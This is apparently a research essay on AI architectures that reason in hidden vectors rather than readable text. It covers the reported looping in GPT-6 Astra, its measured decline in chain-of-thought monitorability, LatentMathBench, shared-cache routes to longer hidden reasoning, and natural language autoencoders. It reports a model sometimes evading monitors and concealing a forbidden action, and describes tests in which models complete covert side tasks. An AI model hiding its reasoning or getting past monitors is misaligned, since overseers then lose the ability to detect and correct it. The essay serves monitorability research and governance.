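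COCONUT easily beats written reasoning on the logic puzzles, but so do models that get the same staged training and never feed a vector back. Most of the gain must therefore come from the training. In maths, feeding vectors back scores 10 points higher than using pause tokens, but written reasoning scores higher still.

The training stages also depend on human-style reasoning. When the researchers skipped them and trained the model to use vectors from the start, it solved only 14.4% of the maths problems, no better than a model trained only on answers. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter model, which is still small.

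### Keeping the words and adding a vector

A more recent design keeps the words and carries a vector alongside them. In the full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, developed mostly at Microsoft, the model picks a token as usual and then combines it with its own final vector to form the next input:

u(t) = W₁ h(t−1) ⊙ σ(W₂ e(t))

Here *h*(t−1) is the final vector from the previous position, *e*(t) is the vector for the chosen token, and *W₁* and *W₂* are learned tables of weights. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each part of *h*(t−1) is passed on.

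As with other designs of this kind, exact training would have to process a passage one token at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate it by running the whole passage through the model, moving every final vector one position to the right, and running the passage again. Each run processes all positions at once. They do this only in the last quarter of training, mostly with two runs and occasionally with three, which increases total training compute by 28%. Without the occasional third run, the model became unstable when it carried vectors further than it had in training, but including it kept the model stable even after 1,000 rounds of feedback.

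The researchers tested models with 1 billion parameters on two maths and two coding benchmarks. After 200 billion tokens of pretraining, the full-bandwidth model averaged 50.1% when it processed each prompt twice. An ordinary transformer averaged 45.3% after the same number of tokens and 50.0% after 400 billion. The extra training runs increased the full-bandwidth model's pretraining compute to the equivalent of 256 billion tokens, so the new design seems to perform better even with equal compute. But the model still scored 47.3% when the researchers turned the feedback off, so some of the gain comes from the extra training runs.

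Xiong and colleagues found that a model's last layer isn't the best source of feedback, because it specialises in predicting the next word. They let every layer read from the deeper layers at the previous token. This improved text prediction by about the same amount at three model sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, and beat the full-bandwidth design at every size. On 17 tests, the largest model's average score rose from 45.1% to 47.0%.

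At 1.6 billion parameters, the new model predicted text as well as an ordinary one trained on 38% more tokens. But it goes through each passage twice during the last quarter of training, which adds roughly 25% to the cost. At equal computing power, the advantage would therefore be about

1.38 / 1.25 ≈ 1.10

or 10%.

Both designs still produce ordinary text that an overseer can read, but the model no longer has to put a conclusion into words before working on it further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes monitoring harder, and suggest developing tools to read the vectors directly. In some tests, their model also wrote shorter reasoning. The reduction was smaller after they had trained the model on worked solutions, perhaps because those solutions spelled out every step.

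One of their experiments suggests that the model used little of the hidden depth available to it. They took four maths answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the internal vectors from the text. After three runs through the model's 24 layers, the next-token prediction was the same 99.88% of the time. Three runs form a chain of 72 steps, while vectors carried across 420 tokens could form a chain of more than 10,000. Three runs could hardly have reproduced a long calculation that never appeared in the text.

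Four answers are a small sample, and nothing in particular would have led the model to hide anything. It also wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, which could reward a model for making fuller use of the vectors. Wang and colleagues propose ways to do such training efficiently but have not tested them.

### A new design that people can still read

DiffusionGemma, with 26 billion parameters, is larger than all of these models and is the best evidence that a new architecture can stay readable. Its hidden depth is about the same as the ordinary Gemma model's if people can read the vectors it passes between rounds of revision, and far greater if they can't.

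Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. "Variable transparency" means people can understand what the model passes from one round to the next. "Algorithmic transparency" means they can also work out from this how the model reached its answer.

The researchers measured variable transparency with the test described earlier, in which they removed unlikely words from the vectors. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "cat" at some position, 38% to "dog", and the remaining 2% to many other words combined. The vector it passes on is 60% of the vector for "cat", 38% of the one for "dog", and traces of the others. A cutoff of 3% removes only the traces, and the researchers applied it in every round and at every position. Keeping only the eight most likely words worked equally well, so the model didn't need information hidden in the traces.

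A list of words can still be meaningless, so the researchers also checked the remaining words in responses to 800 prompts from real users. Most of those above the 3% cutoff matched the final word, a word within ten positions, or something close in meaning. The lists of eight contained more unrelated words, but this is harmless because each list includes eight words even when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one.

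The latent-reasoning model scored about the same as Gemma 4 on monitoring tests adapted from Guan and colleagues, in which another model tries to extract particular facts from the written reasoning. Based on these results, Engels and colleagues believe the latent-reasoning model keeps most of the benefits of written reasoning.

They are less confident about algorithmic transparency. Every word in the block can change in every round, and a later word can influence an earlier one, so the finished text doesn't show the order in which the model worked things out. In their case studies, they found early signs of reasoning out of order. An overseer might be able to read every draft without understanding why the model changed one into the next.

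DiffusionGemma stays readable largely because it turns its final vector into a mixture of words before passing it on, whereas COCONUT passes on the vector itself. So *o* in the earlier formula, the probability that removing a bottleneck takes an opaque design, depends partly on what developers choose to build. Other designs could try the same conversion, but none of these studies measured how much of the full-bandwidth transformer's advantage would remain if it did.

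### New abilities or cheaper ones

In theory, none of these designs lets a model solve problems that an ordinary transformer can't, since Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can carry out any practical computation if it writes enough steps. Wang and colleagues argue that their design still offers something extra, because the early layers of an ordinary transformer, however large, can never use what its late layers computed for previous tokens. This is a real difference in architecture, but in their tests an ordinary transformer reached about the same average score when trained on twice as much text. Xiong and colleagues' gain can likewise be expressed as having more training data, and Loopie's as faster training.

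The strongest evidence for a new ability comes from Zhang and colleagues' small looped transformer, which learned to combine facts that an ordinary transformer of the same depth never learned to combine. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Shi got ordinary transformers to do much better at a similar task by changing how they stored new facts, and a model that can write out its reasoning can state the fact that connects the other two. More hidden depth helps most in the case that worries overseers, when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

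These designs also don't help a model learn a job over several months, the ability that sceptics of scaling mention most often, because the vectors in a looped or feedback model disappear at the end of a session. On this evidence, developers who adopt such designs will mostly do so to save money or data.

Saving data could become more valuable. Wang and colleagues point out that good training text is limited, and that a developer who has run out of it can still use more computation on each token. An ordinary transformer may then be unable to match a vector-feedback model by training on twice as much text, because there wouldn't be enough good text left. It is unknown whether the savings would last at that scale, since the largest vector-feedback model in these studies has only 4 billion parameters.

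## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. The story, which relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, said that the technique makes models reveal less of their thinking, but that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself. The next day, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), an episode of The Information's news show, discussed the security risks. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post about the episode, quotes both the story's claim about the technique and its caveat about Astra.

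Most early commentators did not address the second part. Greenblatt thought that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst thing yet to happen to AI safety. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

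The red line comes largely from the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its co-authors include Pachocki and one of his critics, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. The paper cites the study of Huginn, the looped model that Astra's design reportedly resembles, but it recommends research and measurement and doesn't ban any design. Adler was therefore describing a norm that many researchers share, not a rule that OpenAI had agreed to.

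Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". His reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027* who had feared that nobody would be able to read what such models were planning, called the clarification great news.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

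Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has admitted to looping. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped layers, which would amount to a confirmation. Hashim writes only that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post when asked for details. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks looping is highly likely but notes that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. The training section of the OpenAI system card describes data and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention architecture.

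| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Part of the network is looped | One unnamed person, through The Information |
| Depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's own tests |
| It uses three or four loops | A forum author's guess from Pachocki's statement |
| Its loops share a cache | Conjecture |

Pachocki's statement is consistent with Astra being four times as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. The statement covers all of OpenAI's current frontier models, so Sol's depth could be half of GPT-4's and Astra's could be twice GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check the comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI never published that model's number of layers.

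### Two loops or twice as many layers

OpenAI's defenders say that only total depth matters, whether or not a model loops. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. A token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer model. If a plan takes 1,000 layers of computation, neither model can work it out without writing something down. Developers have been adding layers for years (GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96), and nobody treated that as an emergency.

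*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* uses the same reasoning to compare a model with 32 layers looped twice to one with 64 separate layers. Its author guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights restricts what the second half of the computation can do. Raschka points out that ordinary layers also add computation that nobody can read.

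This argument seems right. If the loops on one token can't pass anything extra to the next, it doesn't matter for monitoring whether the 33rd layer has its own weights. But the argument shows only that looping is as safe as adding the same number of ordinary layers, and adding layers may not be very safe.

The forum author cites an estimate from the June study of time horizons, that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing. If that held generally, doubling the layers would multiply this horizon by

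2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

That is close to the jump researchers measured between GPT-5.5 and Astra. But the estimate comes from comparing open models, and deeper models also tend to be larger and better trained, which could account for much of the relationship. The forum author, who worked on the study, isn't very confident in the estimate. A second run through the same weights also probably helps less than a new set of layers would.

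Another rough estimate suggests that depth is less dangerous. Joey Yudelson calculated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at getting past monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete a forbidden side task unnoticed. By his figures, doubling the layers would improve this ability by only 26–31%. Like the earlier estimate, his is based on time horizons, so it isn't independent evidence.

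### Whether OpenAI could turn up the loops

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's figure but said it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether that would improve its performance. *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* reports a similar worry from Shlegeris, who didn't know whether Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models but thought OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it took the technique further.

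To make an ordinary transformer deeper, a developer has to add layers and train them, which is slow and expensive. A looped model can do most of its training with few loops and then run with more. Huginn worked with 64 loops, although its training rarely used that many. This ability to add depth after training is the best reason to treat looped layers differently from ordinary layers of the same total depth.

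Extra loops help only if the model can use them. The forum post's research summary, written by a language model, mentions another study in which performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, who stopped at two passes, found that more passes also made training less stable. Adding loops might make Astra worse if it resembles Nanbeige, but could give OpenAI a much deeper model almost immediately if it resembles Huginn. Pachocki's statement is consistent with either case.

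Greenblatt also asked whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in a future training run. Recent research is mildly reassuring. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary mixtures of experts with about the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice, making them one and a half times as deep. To offset the extra computation, the researchers made the vectors narrower. Using models with up to 54 billion weights, they estimated that looping reduces the training compute needed for a given quality of text prediction by about 7–18%.

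A company would want that saving, but it comes from repeating half the layers once, and the result doesn't suggest that a hundred repeats would be better. Kahn says looped models can match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power, a much larger saving. That is hard to reconcile with SMELT, and looping mainly saves memory rather than arithmetic.

Many critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If a leading company shows that looping works in a flagship model, others may copy it and go further. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique too, but it cites TechCrunch, which in turn cites The Information. Even if the report is right, discussing the technique doesn't mean that either company uses it.

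OpenAI's researchers seem to share the concern about a race. Korbak, who now works there, wrote that the day a leading company trains a recurrent model at full scale would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, and that "this day is not today". His colleague Micah Carroll said it would be incredibly stupid for companies to start racing because they wrongly believed OpenAI was using neuralese.

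### When a limit per token doesn't limit the whole

All of this assumes that hidden reasoning restarts from the bottom of the stack with each new token. This assumption can fail if a looped model's loops share a cache, as explained in an earlier section.

Suppose a model runs ten loops on each token but has only five slots for storing their results. The sixth loop then overwrites the first loop's result, the seventh overwrites the second's, and so on. On the next token, the first loop reads the first slot, which now holds the sixth loop's result from the previous token. The model can build on that result for five more loops, then overwrite the first slot again for the following token to use.

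Each token therefore extends the hidden chain by about five loops. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could reach roughly 5,000 loops, though no single token gets more than ten. The model would still have to produce tokens to extend the chain, but the reasoning wouldn't have to pass through the words. Geiping and colleagues noted the extra depth when they described Huginn's cache, and presented it as an advantage.

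The phrase "depth of the computation graph" is too ambiguous to settle whether Astra works this way. If OpenAI measured the longest hidden path over a whole answer, Pachocki's statement rules out a shared cache, which would have made the figure enormous. If OpenAI measured one token at a time, Astra could still use a shared cache.

There are reasons to doubt that Astra shares its cache. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between their model's two passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model perform worse, so they released the version with separate caches. Sharing also saves less memory in a model with a small, fixed number of loops than in one with dozens, so separate caches are more practical in the smaller case. Korbak's and Carroll's denials would also be very misleading if Astra carried an unlimited hidden chain from token to token. It probably doesn't, but anyone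 outside OpenAI has to take this on trust.

### LatentMathBench

The person who raised the shared-cache problem then built LatentMathBench, a test for long hidden calculations. Each question lists starting values for a few variables, such as *a* = 8 and *b* = 9, and then a long series of instructions like "*b* = *b* − *d*" and "*c* = *d* − *b*". The model has to reply immediately with the final value of one variable. Most steps depend on earlier ones, and a model with a shared cache could in theory work through them in its vectors as it reads the list. The tester checked that the models used no reasoning tokens.

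Before its success rate fell to 50%, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. But on some long, simple lists, it seemed to predict the answer without doing every step. This is possible with multiplication and division because some results are much more common than others.

The tester therefore wrote two new versions, one using only swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit operation called exclusive or. These operations can produce any output, which removes the most obvious shortcuts. All the models did worse, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

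This large lead is consistent with Astra's long no-CoT time horizon, but it doesn't show how Astra is built. Tracking swaps is the same problem as tracking the ball under the cups, where combining moves in pairs lets a model handle many more of them with only a few more layers. An ordinary transformer that had learned this method could beat a deeper one that hadn't.

The results don't clearly contradict Pachocki either. Under his statement, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol, which would be enough for a fourfold lead if the number of steps grew in proportion to depth. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative, because Astra can be at most twice as deep as GPT-4 but managed seven times as many steps. On the same assumption, something other than depth must account for at least a factor of 3.5. The tester concludes that OpenAI's measure of depth is a poor guide to how much serial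 reasoning a model can do without writing it out. That conclusion is fair whether the extra factor came from training or from a shared cache.

The test also compared only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's software blocked the questions when the tester tried them on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. A similar score from a leading model with a known, ordinary design would show that looping isn't needed.

### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

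OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important facts about the launch, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease" from the system card.

In tests where nobody encouraged Astra to avoid detection, most of the decline came from shorter, less informative reasoning, according to OpenAI. When Astra's reasoning was longer, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did nearly as well as it had with Sol. In a few kinds of task, including ones involving destructive actions, some of the decline remained even when the reasoning was long. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, though partly because, in one test, Astra was clumsier at concealing a forbidden action.

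Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI tested this with harmless instructions, such as using only lowercase letters in the chain of thought. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar increase. The institute could generally still understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed, with more unclear phrases.

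When OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign that it could disguise reasoning it needed to write out. In one test, OpenAI gave the model mathematical side tasks too hard to solve without a chain of thought, and a monitor with access to everything always detected it working on them. This suggests that Astra's long reasoning still has to pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues described, although fewer tasks now need long reasoning.

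OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol and got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for this relies on reading the chain of thought, which has become less informative. The objection is fair for claims about Astra's motives but weaker for tests that check what the model did.

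The cause of the decline is still disputed. Korbak attributes it to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. He says that control over the chain of thought grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. He also says that, across several generations, this control has closely tracked what models can do without writing out their reasoning. But this correlation doesn't rule out architecture as a cause, because it would also appear if looping lets a model do more without writing.

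*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to come from ordinary progress alone, since it goes well beyond the earlier trend and nobody seems to have predicted it. Other possible causes listed in the post include accidental pressure on the chain of thought and a change in training data, which may now contain many discussions of how companies monitor AI reasoning. The post adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst one to have confirmed, because a company can undo a design choice or a training mistake but is unlikely to give up gains in intelligence.

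### What Astra means for the three positions

Astra weakens the case that scaling leaves hidden reasoning about as likely as before. If Korbak is right, no ability was missing, the architecture contributed little, and better training was enough to make a model's reasoning markedly harder to monitor. If he is wrong and looping caused much of that change, OpenAI's latest advance didn't come only from scaling the ordinary transformer. Pachocki now expects progress in general to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in monitoring.

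Astra offers little support for the view that some abilities need new architectures. Nobody has shown that Astra can do something that an ordinary transformer of the same depth couldn't learn, and looping doesn't give it lasting memory. Raschka thinks its success comes mainly from better training methods and data. Someone who holds the view could still accept everything reported about Astra and think the architectural breakthrough is yet to come.

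Astra gives the most support to the view that hidden reasoning will come because it is cheaper. If The Information is right, a leading company put looped layers into its flagship model to improve performance while relying heavily on readable reasoning for safety. That should raise *a*, the chance in the earlier formula that developers go opaque without needing to, for designs with a few loops. Astra is weaker evidence about the much deeper designs that alarmed the critics, and some of it points the other way. OpenAI reportedly limited the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, and SMELT's saving came from repeating half the layers once. Astra doesn't show how long OpenAI would keep such a limit if a design with fifty loops halved the cost.

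## What each answer implies for alignment research and governance

Whether scaling is enough matters more for readable reasoning in some circumstances than in others, and a short calculation shows when. Either scaling is enough or AI needs a new design, so the overall chance that developers adopt hidden reasoning is

P(hidden) = P(scaling suffices) × P(hidden, if scaling suffices) + P(new design needed) × P(hidden, if new design needed)

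Suppose scaling has a 60% chance of being enough. If it is enough, developers have a 20% chance of adopting hidden reasoning anyway. If AI needs a new design, the chance is 70%. With these illustrative figures, the total is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40

Now suppose opaque designs turn out to be so much cheaper that the 20% rises to 60%:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64

Even this may understate the effect of cost. A developer that needs a new design may be able to choose a readable one, but a large saving would also tempt it away from that choice. In the earlier formula, the 70% is *o* + (1 − *o*)·*a*, so *o* is 62.5% when *a* is 20%. If the saving raises *a* to 60%, the 70% becomes 85%, and the total reaches 70%.

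The table shows what happens if someone becomes more confident in scaling.

| Chance of hidden reasoning if scaling suffices / if it doesn't | Total when scaling has a 60% chance | Total when scaling has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 70% | 40% | 25% |
| 60% / 70% | 64% | 61% |

The same change of mind about scaling lowers the forecast by 15 points in the first row and by only 3 in the second. Moving probability from one answer to the other changes the forecast by the amount moved times the difference between the two conditional chances. Arguing about scaling is therefore worthwhile when those chances are far apart, but when they are close, finding out how much opaque designs would save is more useful. The prediction markets on hidden reasoning estimate only the overall probability, so they can't show which row their traders have in mind.

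The formula counts only design changes. It leaves out the kind of decline that OpenAI found in Astra and attributes to the model's greater intelligence. A 60% chance that developers keep reasoning in text therefore can't be read as the chance that the text stays informative.

### Research if scaling is enough

If models keep reasoning in text, research on reading and preserving that text remains valuable. One useful line of work examines how much extra computation readability requires. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation the smaller model needs a monitorability tax. Suppose the smaller model uses a fifth as much computation per token but writes eight times as many tokens. It then uses 8/5, or 1.6 times, as much computation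 per answer, a tax of 60%.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo use the term more broadly, for everything a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. One of the three, in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, asks technical researchers to lower this tax by making it cheaper to train models that reason readably without losing ability. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage, which rewards informative reasoning, is a step toward this. OpenAI also found that a monitor gets more information if it can send the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind the replies.

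After Astra, this research has to do more than preserve the monitorability that models already have. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the growth in Astra's control over its own reasoning. It is also looking for training methods that encourage informative reasoning without giving the model a reason to hide things. The company says it has "real uncertainty" about whether any of this will work.

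Written reasoning is also likely to persuade decision-makers more easily than other evidence would. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, and they count the chain of thought among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act. A minister or a board member can read a model's plan to cheat on a test, but would have to trust a researcher's interpretation of a pattern in its vectors.

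### Research if designs change

In his talk, Korbak said the most worrying of the threats he listed was probably a move from transformers to architectures that reason in vectors. If that happens, methods that read a model's internal states become much more valuable.

A natural language autoencoder is a recent method of this kind, introduced by researchers at Anthropic. It tries to describe a model's internal vectors in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critical study, explains that researchers build both of its parts by modifying the model they want to read. It works as follows:

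1. Researchers choose a layer of the model and record a vector, *h*, that the layer produces.
2. The first part, the verbalizer, receives *h* and writes a description of it.
3. The second part, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Its attempt is *ĥ*.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when *ĥ* points in nearly the same direction as *h*.

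The verbalizer can be trained without labels for what each vector means. If the reconstructor can rebuild *h* from the description alone, the description must contain a good deal of information about *h*. Training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the model, so the researchers first trained them on vectors paired with Claude's summaries of the text that came before each vector.

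Researchers measure the match with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Even unrelated vectors from one model may be fairly similar, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales the result:

score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here *floor* is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong vectors. If the floor is 0.5 and a reconstruction reaches 0.9, the score is 0.8.

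A high-scoring description can still contain false claims. It might get the topic right and one important detail wrong, and the reconstructor could still come close to the original vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* argues that, in practice, changing a claim affects the reconstruction and the model itself differently. It proposes training the model to be easier to decode. That could make the model worse at predicting text, so the study also measures this loss, which it calls a tax.

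In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on tasks an auditor might do: bringing out knowledge that a model had but didn't state, detecting whether a hint had misled the model, and catching the model silently making something up. Results improved when the autoencoder could use vectors from several layers and positions, and the researchers also reduced the number of false claims it made. Every test result improved early in training, but some of the auditing results got worse with longer training. This fits the doubt about reconstruction scores, since longer training improves the match between vectors, which is not quite what an auditor needs.

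Another common objection is that the verbalizer's output may reflect only the nearby text, not the vector's deeper content. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same model, each with a different secret word, received identical text. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, so its answers can't have come from the text alone.

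That experiment also matters for models that keep changing. Researchers train each autoencoder for one model, and training a new one for every altered copy would cost more than the audit. In the experiment, a verbalizer trained on the original model still detected differences between the altered copies, though the alterations were small. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that nobody had yet tested whether these descriptions combine consistently. An auditor would need that consistency to trust a description of how two versions of a model differ.

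A new architecture would need a new autoencoder, which might be harder to build. For an ordinary transformer, a summary of the preceding text is a sensible first guess at what a vector is about, but it would probably be a poor guess for a model that had fed its vectors back into itself a thousand times since it last wrote a word. The autoencoder also relies on the model's command of English, which may not extend to concepts the model developed without words.

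A company couldn't solve the problem by putting an autoencoder between one pass and the next and calling the result written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues exclude such text from their definition of readable output, even if it looks like English, when the developer has strongly optimised it to carry information about vectors.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicts that within a year, monitors that read a model's internals will do at least as well as monitors that read its chain of thought. Greenblatt doesn't expect strong, working tools that soon. He says internal methods could still beat chain-of-thought monitoring within a year if written reasoning loses nearly all its value, which would not be reassuring. He also finds it unsettling to rely on one AI to decode another's vectors, which is how a verbalizer works.

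Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. Companies have begun to use linear probes in some of their products. These are simple classifiers that test for one property in a model's vectors, and more advanced tools remain experimental. *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases* proposes a separate system that would translate hidden reasoning into text for overseers. This translator would have to pass the same kinds of tests as an autoencoder.

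Some oversight methods don't depend on how a model reasons. A monitor can watch what the model does, and software can block a suspicious action, undo it, or make the model try again. Taylor and colleagues regard watching actions as a minimum for oversight, but not sufficient alone, because it works best when the harm is obvious. Developers can also train models to be honest and to report their own misbehaviour. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight, but it is hard to know whether a model that is honest in training will be honest in use.

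### Choosing research before the answer is known

The 2022 forum essay *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* suggested that too much AI safety work was going into aligning transformers. It predicted that a completely different architecture would soon overtake them, and named several candidates, including Hopfield networks, energy-based models and designs found by simulated evolution. Some of the work on transformers, such as cleaning up training data, might carry over to a successor, but nobody could predict how much.

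The essay based its doubts about transformers on models that now look primitive. GPT-3 got 35% on multiple-choice questions about basic physics, where guessing would get 25%. The essay concluded that such models mostly fill in gaps between examples they have seen, and would struggle to find rules that hold beyond those examples.

None of those candidates has replaced the transformer. Even Astra is reportedly a transformer that repeats some of its layers. A researcher who moved to Hopfield networks in 2022 would have missed the period when transformers became the systems that needed oversight. The advice was therefore wrong for at least the next four years, but the worry behind it has held up better. Monitoring written reasoning became practical only after developers trained models to reason at length in text, and a change of design could make much of that work obsolete.

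A simple example shows how the probability of hidden reasoning could guide a funder. Suppose a project on written reasoning is worth 10 units if reasoning stays in text and nothing if it doesn't. A project on reading vectors is worth 3 units if reasoning stays in text and 8 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of hidden reasoning, their expected values are

written reasoning: 10 × (1 − p)

reading vectors: 3 × (1 − p) + 8 × p

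When *p* is 40%, the project on written reasoning is worth 6 units and the project on vectors is worth 5. When *p* is 64%, they are worth 3.6 and 6.2. The better choice switches at about 47%, so a modest change in the forecast could reverse the decision. These values are invented, and a real funder would support both kinds of project. The example also treats *p* as fixed, although a more efficient way to keep reasoning readable would lower it.

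Some work is useful whichever answer is right. Watching a model's actions doesn't depend on its architecture. Testing whether monitors catch a misbehaving model is also useful, provided the monitors are allowed to use any available tools. Measuring what models can do without written steps would show whether hidden reasoning is growing, and Ward and colleagues' results suggest it grows even in ordinary transformers.

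The policy report's co-author also wants researchers to estimate how much more efficient opaque designs are likely to be. That estimate would help settle whether the opening calculation should put the chance of hidden reasoning, if scaling is enough, closer to 20% or 60%. Delaney and colleagues recommend that researchers outside the companies study how to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

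### From good intentions to reports

The three answers pose different problems for governance. If scaling is enough and opaque designs save little, companies lose almost nothing by agreeing to keep reasoning in text. If opaque designs are much cheaper, every company might be better off if none used them, but each would worry that a rival will, which Delaney and colleagues call a coordination problem. They consider voluntary agreements, national laws and international agreements. How strong the arrangement has to be depends on the extra cost of keeping reasoning readable. If AI needs an opaque design to gain some important ability, a rule against such designs would also forbid that ability and be much harder to sustain.

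The position paper of July 2025 asked little of companies. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum turned this into four norms for the industry:

- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results.
- All else equal, they should avoid training the chain of thought to look nice.
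- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need written steps for long serial reasoning, until other methods give similar insight into a model.
- They should treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

Under the second norm, the Forum declines to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, because public attention might push companies to clean it up. Without publication, outsiders would depend even more on companies' own tests.

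The words "all else equal" weaken the third norm in the case that matters most. If an opaque design halves the cost of a model, all else isn't equal, and the norm doesn't specify how large a saving would justify the change. Under the fourth norm, the Forum suggests that a developer might turn down a slight gain in ability that made the reasoning much less legible, but it gives no similar guidance on large gains. It also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. For example, rewarding good reasoning steps might make a model safer even though it puts pressure on the chain of thought.

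Taylor and colleagues' May report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse despite good intentions, including opaque reasoning, memories stored as vectors, and models that recognise when they are being tested. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in vectors will become dominant. The UK AI Security Institute warns that some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on. The report recommends that developers track and report changes in these properties, design systems so that people can still oversee them, and invest in fallbacks.

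Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published on 10 September 2026, sets out in three parts what such reports could contain.

The first is information about architecture, verified by an outside party. Redwood suggests using opaque serial depth, because a company can use this one number to show how much hidden reasoning a design allows without giving away the design. Companies would report the rough range of depths across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes they use only internally. A company that reported only on released models could develop an opaque design for a year before anyone outside knew, and by then it would be expensive to abandon.

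A company could state each depth as a multiple of an openly published model's depth, calculated by the same published method, such as "1.5 times as deep as Gemma 4 31B, over a full answer." This would tell outsiders more than Pachocki's comparison of Astra to GPT-4, whose depth is secret, while revealing little more about the design.

Depth doesn't capture everything that matters when many agents work together, so Redwood also wants companies to disclose whether agents exchange vectors, store shared memories as vectors, or receive parts of each other's caches. Companies could also, or instead, compare a model's ability without written steps to its overall ability. The two normally rise together, so a new design that raised ability without written steps much more than past experience would predict probably allows more hidden reasoning.

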